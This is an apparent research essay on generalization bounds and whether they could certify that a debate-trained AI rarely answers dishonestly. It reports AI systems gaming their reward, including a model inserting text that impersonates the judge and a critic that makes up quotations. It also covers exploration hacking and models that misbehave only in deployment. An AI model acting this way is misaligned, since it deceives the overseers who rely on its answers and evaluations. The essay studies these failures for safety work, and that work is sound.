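The surrogate can be a compressed network, one with a PAC-Bayes bound, or one that the training algorithm could rebuild from a small part of the training set. In the last case, the remaining examples serve as a test set, but the bound must account for the choice of the small part. Choosing 500 examples out of 50,000 adds about 17 percentage points to the bound. The experiments cover several original networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The method certifies these networks without changing them or assuming anything about how they were trained, but the unlabelled examples must come from the same distribution as future inputs.

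Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's own internal representation, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each input. They divide the training data into five parts and train a separate network without each part. A simple classifier then labels each left-out example by a vote among the training examples with the most similar representations. The bound on the original network adds three terms:

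- the error of the simple classifier on the left-out examples;
- how often it disagrees with the network trained without them;
- how often that network disagrees with the original, measured on fresh inputs without labels.

For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the bound on the error is 12.4 percent. On CIFAR-100 it is 44.6 percent, which is informative for a task with 100 classes. The bound applies to the original network without modifying it, but computing it requires training five more networks. Its third term directly measures whether training is stable, the property that Gastpar and colleagues linked to tight bounds.

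One could replace the first two terms with something tighter by counting the second network's errors on the left-out examples, since these have labels. Using the simple classifier is still useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues deliberately destroyed the grouping of classes in the representation, the network still fitted all its training data but no longer generalized.

They also report a bound of 23.1 percent on ImageNet, using representations from DINOv2, an image model trained on other data. The bound covers only the simple classifier built on them. It assumes that DINOv2 doesn't depend on the evaluation images, and amounts to a test on about 10,000 held-out examples.

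*Sparse Semantic Dimension* also relies on held-out data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound includes a penalty that depends on how many of these features the data activate, and a term for the difference between the original model and a version that runs on the rewritten activity. It holds for the original GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, assuming that both the model and the autoencoder were fixed before the evaluation. The bounds become better than random guessing at about 50,000 evaluation samples. The paper acknowledges that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter limit on the same data, but presents its own bound as useful for linking generalization to the model's features.

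Than and Phan's bound applies to unmodified networks and requires only the training data. They divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. They tested 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters and report informative bounds for all of them, such as 0.3 for a network with a validation error of 0.2. However, *Bound to Disagree* classes these bounds as vacuous.

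A more serious problem is that the theorem can't be correct as stated. It covers any model that depends on the training data, and the penalty in its computable version depends only on the number of examples and how they are spread over the regions. A function that is right on every training image and wrong on every other image has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1. Yet for 1.28 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the formula limits its error to about 0.26. Zhang and colleagues' objection from the random-label experiments applies here too. The proof seems to fail where it treats the trained model as fixed, because the training sample is no longer a random draw once we know which model it produced. The reported limits would be valid for examples that weren't used in training, but Hoeffding's inequality would then give tighter ones.

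A different way to get a short description is to keep the network's weights fixed and optimize only its prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* bounds the error of a prompt that has Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech. A language model supplies the prior by assigning a probability to each possible prompt. The best result came from "Is this hate speech?", which takes only about 25 bits to encode. With 160 examples and 90 percent confidence, the paper reports an error bound of 0.468, compared with a measured test error of 0.112.

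That bound seems to be miscalculated. The printed formula gives 0.61 for these numbers, and the reported value comes from omitting a factor of 2 in the last term. With the same confidence term, the sharper PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives about 0.37, so the data still support a bound better than random guessing.

### Do compression bounds explain generalization?

Wilson, who co-authored the 2022 paper with Lotfi, argues that bounds of this kind explain much of what seemed mysterious about deep learning. He thinks a good learner should have a class rich enough to fit almost anything and a preference for simple functions within it. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it rules nothing out. One of his examples is a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty on each term that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

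Compression bounds have the same structure. They are small when a network fits its data and has a short description, no matter how many other functions it could have represented.

Wilson gives evidence that larger networks can take less memory to store after training and compression than smaller ones. Some of these bounds therefore improve as parameters are added, whereas a VC bound gets worse. These bounds can also reproduce double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. During the second fall, the larger networks fit the training data about equally well but compress further.

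He gives three answers to the objection that the bounds describe unrealistic models. Compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. How well a large network compresses is evidence about why it generalizes. And some newer bounds for language models with billions of parameters don't use this kind of compression.

The first answer depends on the case. Zhu and colleagues' student networks lost between 3 and 16 percent of their teachers' accuracy, even though the method was designed to keep those losses small. For certification, the objection can be met by using the compressed network or measuring its disagreement with the original. The objection is harder to dismiss when the goal is to explain generalization. If two networks generalize equally well but one compresses better, their bounds differ, so part of the bound reflects the quality of the compression method.

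Zhang and Louis report that the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues fail their robustness tests despite being the tightest available. They also found that a widely used PAC-Bayes measure has nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the real errors are very different. They prefer a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. It is non-vacuous, ranks the three datasets correctly and follows the fall in error as data are added. But its value doesn't depend on the optimizer, and the approximation used to compute it leaves out how networks learn new features during training.

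Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much prior weight falls on models with each level of training error. In their example, one model makes no errors on 500 training examples, a second is wrong on half of them, and each has half the prior weight. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 6.2 percent. With the same settings, if the first model had a prior weight of one in a million, the limit would be about 19 percent. A good bound therefore needs a prior that already favours good models, and the bound doesn't explain why the prior favours them.

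Many of the tightest PAC-Bayes results get such a prior by training it on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the remaining data then work much like a test set, and that the guarantees are usually close to those from an ordinary test. This criticism doesn't apply to priors based on description length, which don't depend on the data. Lotfi and colleagues recommend them for explaining generalization for that reason.

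Wilson's case is therefore strongest as an answer to the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues posed in 2016. Some enormous networks are simple in a precise sense, and their simplicity limits their error on new data. The remaining question is why training finds networks that compress so well. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow, and cites experiments in which networks generalized even when their weights were guessed at random until they fit the data. He still considers it an open question why the bias towards simplicity is stronger in larger models.

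## What would a bound on a debater's dishonesty have to assume?

Zhu and colleagues proved a useful bound for models whose answers a program can check. If a judge replaces the program, their theorem outlines a certificate for debaters. The certificate assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, the judge's verdicts reveal wrong answers, the opponent doesn't change, and the resulting limit is below the error rate the user can tolerate. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss debate, so the certificate and the calculations based on it are unpublished inferences from their theorem.

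### The certificate

In a debate, a debater h answers a question, an opponent attacks the answer, and a judge accepts or rejects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and defines honesty as giving correct answers. The loss on a question is then 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the debater's dishonesty rate is its average loss over all the questions it might receive.

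The developer usually can't observe this loss, only the judge's verdicts. Let r̂(h) be the share of m training questions on which the judge rejects the trained debater's answer, and let C be the number of bits in a file that records what training changed. Let J be the probability, on a new question, that the debater gives a wrong answer and the judge accepts it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

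P(h answers wrongly) ≤ r̂(h) + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ) + J

The first two terms are a compression bound on how often the judge will reject the debater's answers to new questions. J accounts for the wrong answers that the judge fails to reject.

The certificate doesn't need Zhu and colleagues' factor of 1 + 1/√n for n attempts per question. Each question's average over n debates is between 0 and 1 and independent of the averages for other questions, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to these averages.

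A debater can give a correct answer and still be dishonest if it defends that answer with claims it has reason to think false. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), for example, the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced the method, suggests telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes. Even then, the judge would not punish false claims that nobody exposed.

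### Do later questions resemble the training questions?

The certificate still assumes that all questions are drawn independently from one distribution, and debate doesn't remove that assumption. Irving and colleagues write that they did not design debate to solve robustness problems and that they expect developers to need other methods alongside it.

A small change in the mix of questions after training can raise the debater's error rate only slightly. If 5 percent of later questions are of a kind that never appeared in training, and the debater gets all of them wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most 5 percentage points. But the developer has to know that the share is 5 percent, and can't learn this from the training data.

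Dependence between questions can weaken the certificate more. Suppose that 10,000 training questions cover 500 documents, with 20 questions on each, and that a debater who misreads a document gets all 20 wrong. The sample then contains only 500 independent draws. For a file of 5,800 bits, the penalty (the square-root term in the certificate) rises from 0.45 to 2.0. For the same reason, sub-claims within one debate don't count as separate examples.

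The distribution also includes the setting in which the debater receives a question. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained debater can answer without a debate. Because the answer comes before the debate, omitting the debate doesn't change the answer as long as the debater can't detect the omission. If some cue reveals the omission, the debater could be honest only when an opponent is present, which would make it saferous in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense.

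Buhl and colleagues propose restricting the system to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, using debates to check every answer or action, and retraining the system at regular intervals while it is in use. Retraining keeps the training questions up to date, but each retrained version needs its own certificate. Covering a hundred versions at once adds a negligible amount, less than 5, to a sum of about 4,040 under the square root. A change in the questions matters more, because only those from the new distribution then count towards m.

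### From rejected answers to wrong answers

When a debater gives a wrong answer, the judge either rejects it or accepts it. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the probability that the judge rejects the debater's answer plus J, the probability that the answer is wrong and the judge accepts it. J can't exceed the judge's overall error rate, which also includes rejections of correct answers. So the debater's error rate is at most its rejection rate plus the judge's error rate.

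A different form of the inequality is sometimes tighter. If the judge accepts a fraction f of this debater's wrong answers, then

P(h answers wrongly) ≤ P(the judge rejects h's answer) / (1 − f)

With a rejection rate of 2 percent, the limit is 4 percent if the judge misses half of the wrong answers and 40 percent if the judge misses 95 percent of them. This explains why Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic judging errors but expect random ones to average out over training. A judge who overlooks mistakes at random still catches a fixed share of them. If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of mistake, training can shift the debater's wrong answers toward that kind, and f, the share the judge misses, approaches 1.

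The first debate experiment showed this kind of concentration. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, before a judge that saw only the six pixels they revealed between them. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent after a debate in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. The lies that succeeded on the other 11.1 percent of images were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread across many digits.

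J therefore has to describe the judge's errors on the trained debater's answers. An error rate from before training could be far too low. Kenton and colleagues found this when they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with a weaker frozen model as the judge. When the model answered without an opponent, its reward on problems outside the training set kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a certificate for the reward alone would have improved as the answers got worse.

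Debate largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer when a critic argued against each answer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques.

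Kenton and colleagues also found a smaller gap between training and validation rewards with an AI judge than with a program that checked answers. So in these experiments, overfitting to the training problems was a smaller problem than the fact that winning no longer meant the model's answer was right.

A judge's errors also depend on the opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, without any training. In three pairings, adding a critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

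Lechner and colleagues prove that a poor opponent can make verdicts worthless even if the judge follows its rules perfectly. In their example, the debater answers one question with two possible answers, using either a strong or a weak argument. The strong argument leads to the correct verdict whatever the opponent replies, but after the weak argument, the opponent's reply determines the verdict. The debater starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after losing. If the opponent always gives the reply that favours the debater, then one time in four the debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, never loses, and so never corrects its answer. On average, the debater loses at most 1.5 debates in total but is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

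The usual objective doesn't rule out an opponent like this. Against a debater who always has the strong argument, every opponent loses every round, so all opponents have the same worst-case loss. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. The number of wrong answers is then at most the debater's losses plus the opponent's avoidable losses. In the certificate, J has to cover the opponent's failures as well as the judge's.

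Wrong verdicts during training can also cause more mistakes than there are wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which a learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. The inequality with J still holds because J counts every accepted wrong answer, whatever its cause. But a judge who errs in 1 percent of training debates may produce a debater who errs far more often.

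Measuring J requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where people can check the judge, but warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work suggesting that diverse juries may reduce the risk from systematic errors and describes judge exploitation as an open problem.

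### Does the opponent stay the same?

In self-play, one model argues both sides, so the opponent changes whenever the debater does. Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of weights this way. Such training produces verdicts on thousands of different versions of both debaters, but r̂(h) must be computed from verdicts on the final debater facing the opponent that the certificate is about.

Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to tasks with several turns, such as querying a database before answering. If the environment responds deterministically, the proof doesn't change. If its responses are random, the proof still works as long as they are a fixed function of the earlier turns and of random numbers that don't depend on the model. The extension doesn't cover environments that change over time, including those that behave differently after training.

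A debate can meet these conditions if the developer freezes the opponent and the judge. When both are language models, the developer can treat their random choices the same way as the debater's own. The verdict is then a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the debater. To calculate r̂(h), the developer has to rerun the final debater on the training questions and have the judge decide every new debate.

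The frozen opponent may also have learned from the training questions. If it is a copy of the final debater, the penalty stays the same, because one file describes both. If it is a separately trained model, the description must also include its file. With 5,800 bits for each model and 10,000 questions, this raises the penalty from 0.45 to 0.63. A judge trained on these debates would also add to the description.

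Freezing the opponent makes the calculation valid, but the certificate is weak if that opponent is bad at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in self-play in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. If the developer freezes the opponent after it has forgotten how to expose lies, the judge rejects few answers and J is large.

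### How many debates would be enough?

The table shows the penalty for a model with 4 billion parameters at 95 percent confidence. Storing all its retrained weights at 16 bits each takes a file of 64 billion bits. The small update takes 5,800 bits, close to the average of the four files that Zhu and colleagues produced.

| What the file describes | Penalty with 10,000 questions | Questions needed for a penalty of 0.01 |
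|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1,490 | 222 trillion |
| Small update | 0.45 | 20 million |
| Small updates for debater and opponent | 0.63 | 40 million |
| Small update, no answer ever rejected | 0.40 | 404,000 |

The extra factor in Zhu and colleagues' formula, with 64 debates per question, raises the result for the small update from 0.45 to 0.51 and the number of questions required from 20 million to nearly 26 million. The last row uses the sharper bound for functions with no training errors.

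Suppose the judge rejects 2 percent of the debater's answers to 10,000 questions and J is 5 percent. With the small update, the certificate guarantees only that the debater's error rate is at most 52 percent, and guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50 percent. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a file of at most about 270 bits, or about 34 characters of plain text. A penalty of 0.01 is impossible with 10,000 questions, because the confidence term alone contributes 0.012.

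Getting the penalty for the small update down to 0.01 would require 20 million debates, which would take about 1,700 working years to judge if a person needed ten minutes for each. Irving and colleagues propose training models to predict human verdicts, which would make this feasible but add the models' prediction errors to J. More debates can't reduce J, so if J is 5 percent, the certificate stays above 5 percent however many questions the developer collects.

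The limit on the error rate has to be lower when a single wrong answer can do more harm. Buhl and colleagues argue only for low-stakes uses, where a few bad decisions can't cause much damage before the next retraining. They cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it can. A system that takes 10,000 actions between retrainings with an error rate of 1 percent makes 100 errors on average, so the developer would have to show that 100 coordinated errors couldn't cause a disaster. If a single error could cause one, even a limit of 0.01 percent is too weak, because it still allows one error on average in those 10,000 actions.

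### What a perfect record leaves open

If the judge accepted every answer the debater gave in training, the debater may be honest. It may instead have memorized which answer the judge prefers on each training question, which a large model can easily do. Or it may have learned the judge's preferences in general, so that it also wins on new questions, including those where the judge prefers a wrong answer. The training record is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

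A short file limits how much a debater can have memorized. An update of 5,800 bits can't store 10,000 verdicts decided by coin flips exactly, but by a standard result in information theory, it could in principle reproduce them with about 850 mistakes. A debater that memorized verdicts this way would have a training error of 8.5 percent and an error of 50 percent on new questions, a gap of 41.5 points. The 45-point penalty is therefore close to the smallest that any bound based only on the file's length could give.

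A certificate for winning can rule out a debater that only memorized verdicts, but not one that learned the judge's preferences. More training questions wouldn't help, because that debater would win on those too. A perfect record can even be a warning sign. If a judge rejects 2 percent of correct answers at random, an honest debater will almost certainly be rejected at least once in 10,000 debates. A debater that is never rejected either argues well enough to prevent the judge's mistakes or gives the answers the judge wants.

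A vacuous bound is not evidence of dishonesty. The penalty of 1,490 for full retraining depends only on the number of weights, the number of questions and the confidence level, so it is the same for an honest debater and a dishonest one.

### An opponent that searches for weak points

The certificate limits an average, so a debater can still be dishonest every time a few rare questions come up. With an error rate of 1 percent, somebody who can try 1,000 independently chosen questions will almost certainly find one that the debater gets wrong. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a system into rare but unsafe states. An opponent might find these cases before an attacker does by searching for flaws in the answer to a given question, or for questions that the debater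 answers dishonestly.

The ordinary game covers only flaws in a given answer, because the opponent doesn't choose the question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents rules under which training to win should lead to correct behaviour in most cases. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and the opponent's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on the debater's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this with a protocol that works for every individual question.

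Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and the debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the papers it cites. An opponent that checks one cited paper at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the debater says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper would make the claim false, and the opponent might have to check all 50 cited papers to find it. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

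The debate then continues on the chosen sub-claim until it reaches a statement that a person can judge directly. If the chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least one in four at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 3,070 repetitions raise this to 95 percent. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking every branch would mean judging more than 9 billion statements. The paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

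The opponent can calculate which sub-claims to pick and how often, rather than learn this from training questions. If the developer runs these debates on every question the system receives in use, the guarantee doesn't need the compression penalty or the assumption that the questions resemble earlier ones. It still requires a person to judge the final statements correctly and the debater to have arguments that hold despite small errors. If the debater answers without a debate, or a trained network replaces the calculation, the guarantee must again account for generalization.

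Searching for bad questions is a different task, and results in Go suggest that it can work. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack the Go program KataGo. The attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They didn't play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself, and this had not protected it from an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. The weakness persisted even in versions that had trained against the attack.

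Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would have earned more reward. A developer could also let the opponent choose the questions. A dishonest answer to any of them would show that the debater isn't always honest, even if that question would almost never come up in ordinary use. If one question in a million triggers dishonesty, 10,000 random questions have only a 1 percent chance of including one. The opponent could instead search for such questions by following hints, such as inconsistent answers to similar questions.

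The results of such a search can't go into the certificate, because the questions aren't random draws from the distribution. A search that finds nothing doesn't bound the error rate either, unless someone can show that it would have found any problem that existed. Unlike in Go, where the rules settle who won, the opponent in a debate is rewarded by the judge, so it may find questions on which the judge is easy to mislead instead of questions on which the debater is dishonest. Kenton and colleagues' critic did something similar when it had no word limit, winning against almost every answer, right or wrong.

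## What other evidence could limit a debater's dishonesty on unseen questions?

A certificate based on training debates needs a large penalty because the debater was trained on those same questions. Testing the finished debater on new questions removes the penalty, but somebody has to know the right answers. For questions nobody can answer, researchers have proposed continuing to train the debater while it is in use, or designing a debate game in which the debater's average payoff indicates how often it is right.

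### Testing on held-out questions

Suppose a developer finishes training, draws n new questions from the distribution that the debater will face, and checks every answer. A debater with error rate p gets them all right with probability (1 − p)^n. If it does, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The remaining values satisfy

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

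The number of weights doesn't appear. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed with no wrong answers | Questions needed with one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

For the small update in the previous section, limiting the debater's dishonesty on unseen questions to 1 percent requires a perfect record on 404,000 training questions, but only 299 held-out questions. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more than 299 because it also covers error rates near one half, where test results vary most.

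The developer has to fix the number of questions in advance, because adding more after the first wrong answer gives the debater a second chance that the table doesn't account for.

The developer also has to recognize wrong answers. If the check misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it misses an unknown share, there is no limit. Checking against a list of correct final answers won't catch false claims a debater makes to defend a correct answer.

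The developer must not use the test questions to train or choose the model. If the developer tests 100 versions and keeps one with a perfect score, the union bound raises the limit from 3/n to 7.6/n, so ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 7,600 questions. If the developer retrains the debater to fix errors found in a test, those questions become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

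A test can limit dishonesty on later questions only if they come from the same distribution as the test questions, as with any bound from training data, and the debater behaves the same way in the test as in use. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluation becomes unreliable when a model can distinguish training from testing and complies selectively. Researchers have deliberately built models that misbehave only in deployment, and a debater like this could pass a test of any length. In some cases, training against such hidden behaviour made it worse.

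A developer can partly address this by checking a random sample of the answers the debater has already given users. The debater can't tell from a question whether its answer will be checked, because the developer chooses the sample afterwards. But somebody still has to know the right answer, and users may already have acted on a wrong one.

### Why known answers are scarce

Debate is most useful for tasks without known answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who had correct answers could train on them instead of relying on a judge. Their examples of tasks that need debate are summarizing long documents or records of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and weighing subjective values.

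Testing a debater on such tasks can take many years of work. Buhl and colleagues consider AI research tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days of work in 2025. If establishing the right answer took as long as doing the task, 2,995 questions would take between 60 and 180 working years. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in a million would take at least 60,000 working years. Checking an answer may be quicker than finding one, but a well-hidden flaw in the argument can make checking take just as long.

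Developers could test the debater on easier questions. In one approach, called sandwiching, people supervise a model on questions that are too hard for them but not for experts, and the results are compared with the experts' answers. UK AISI cautions that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, so these tasks may hide the methods' failures. A perfect score on 2,995 mathematics problems statistically limits the error rate on similar problems, but not on research advice.

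### A debate-training experiment

Early experiments that trained debaters mostly measured the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment from August 2026 also measured whether the debater's own answers were right. They randomly split their mathematics problems in half, for training and validation. The frozen judge voted eight times on each exchange between the model's two roles, solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Debate training did not use the known answers.

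The table lists the previous section's peak accuracies on the validation problems and the lower ends of their 95 percent intervals. All values are in percent.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Known answers | 77.3 | 75.9 |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the validation problems, so the debater became better at the task than its judge. But the best debater was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems. The experiment is evidence that training with debate works better than training with a judge alone, but it doesn't show that a debate-trained model rarely errs.

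The intervals also fall short of a proper held-out test. Kenton and colleagues picked each run's peak on the validation problems and then reported accuracy on the same problems, which tends to overstate the peaks. Reporting accuracy on a third set of problems, used only once, would avoid this. They also treated several attempts at one problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of the comparison between methods. They could have averaged the attempts at each problem instead.

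Without a critic, the model began inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90 percent of cases after 30 percent of training and in nearly all cases after 60 percent, and this also worked on new problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between training and validation rewards widened much more for training with known answers than for training with the judge alone. They conclude that learning to fool a judge generalizes more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

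With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts. But when the team weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to short responses, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The same weights played both roles, so a model can learn to lie in one role while its answers in the other become more accurate, and a test of final answers would miss the lying.

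In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered almost to its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than learned misaligned behaviour.

Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, which suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. A developer who needs a frozen opponent for a certificate should therefore freeze it only after training.

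### Training that continues during use

Buhl and colleagues' safety case doesn't depend on a test set that represents all future questions. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system answers at most a small fraction ε′ of questions wrongly.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use.
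4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

A plateau in rewards isn't enough to establish the first claim. A debater might deliberately avoid a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might notice a flaw in its opponent's argument and not mention it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule it out and describe it as a major gap.

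The second claim can't rest on known answers, so it relies on comparing the real debate with an imaginary, complete one that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. A developer would have to prove that the two give nearly the same answers, and then argue that the complete debate's answers are mostly true. That argument is less certain. Some good judgements, such as which research direction is promising, may be hard to defend by deductive argument. A false claim might also survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, because each branch would look correct on its own.

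The regular retraining described in the previous section supports the third claim. It takes place after every k decisions and uses the same reward as before. If the questions change, the system may make more mistakes for a while, but the next rounds of training should correct it. Buhl and colleagues express this as a limit on regret, the total amount by which the system does worse than an aligned one. If c is the most harm that a single decision can do, the regret over T decisions is at most of order

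c k √T + c ε′ T

Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision, c(k/√T + ε′). If the system retrains after every 100 decisions (k = 100) and ε′ is 1 percent, the average is about 0.11c after a million decisions and 0.02c after 100 million, leaving out constants. The k/√T term shrinks as T grows, but ε′ doesn't, because it comes from errors that the training reward doesn't penalize.

Every term contains c, so Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to low-stakes uses. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would be too late. To support the fourth claim, they propose running the system in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The system would then send back a research report, and the developer would reset the data centre. They also propose training a separate version of the model to check the report in several debates, and using the report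 only if it passes all of them.

If each debate independently missed a flaw 10 percent of the time, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But a flaw that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge could pass all five. UK AISI similarly argues that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, while an advanced model might choose where to make them.

Continued training also depends on the quality of the judge. Kenton and colleagues' model eventually got worse with more training when it had no critic. Their evidence that debate prevents this comes only from mathematics problems. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their own argument is not strong with current techniques.

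### Learning from verdicts alone

Online learning theory bounds the total number of mistakes a learner makes as it answers a sequence of questions and improves along the way. These bounds hold for any sequence, even one that an opponent chooses, so they don't require the questions to come from a fixed distribution.

Suppose the correct rule is one of 1,024 candidates, and the learner finds out the right answer after each question. If the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates support, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

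The limit on mistakes still depends on the richness of the class. By the same argument, a learner choosing among all the updates that fit in 5,800 bits makes at most 5,800 mistakes, but the limit for a network with a billion 16-bit weights is 16 billion. No computer could keep track of so many candidates. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so a long period without mistakes doesn't rule out one on the next question.

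Lechner and colleagues apply this approach to debate in their November 2026 paper. The two debaters are a proposer, who answers each question, and a responder. They see only the judge's verdicts and, unlike an ordinary online learner, never find out the right answer. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. For each possible judge, every question has exactly one answer that the proposer can defend against all replies, and this is the correct answer.

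Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension, d, which depends on the set of possible judges. They prove that two deterministic debaters who cooperate to find the truth can limit their total mistakes to at most d, and that no such pair can guarantee fewer. The dimension has to count possible past mistakes as well as future ones, because the debaters may not know which of their earlier answers were wrong.

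They also give an example in which opposing debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. One question has a fixed but unknown answer, which the judge always announces correctly. All other questions have the known answer 0, but the proposer is guaranteed to win only if it picks the right one of two arguments. The right argument changes unpredictably from question to question, so even a proposer that always answers 0 may lose half its debates.

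Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question the first time it comes up. A proposer that only minimizes its worst-case losses doesn't need to learn it. If it guesses at random every time, it gives wrong answers and loses in half of its debates on the special question. That is no worse than the losses it can't avoid on the other questions, so it still meets its objective.

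The problem in this example is the objective. An opposing proposer that remembered the judge's verdict on the special question would also make only one mistake. The cooperative result is also hard to use for safety because it assumes that both debaters are trying to find the truth. Debate gives the debaters opposing goals because developers can't assume this.

The result about unreliable judges is more worrying because k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, if 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually approaches 1 percent, but in debate the error rate may always stay above the judge's.

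In a simple example of how verdicts can lose their value, the correct answer is either 0 for every question or 1 for every question. Each debate has four possible combinations of arguments, and one of them, which varies unpredictably, leads to the wrong verdict, so the debaters get the right verdict three quarters of the time. By following the majority of past verdicts, they can learn the answer and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the sequence is.

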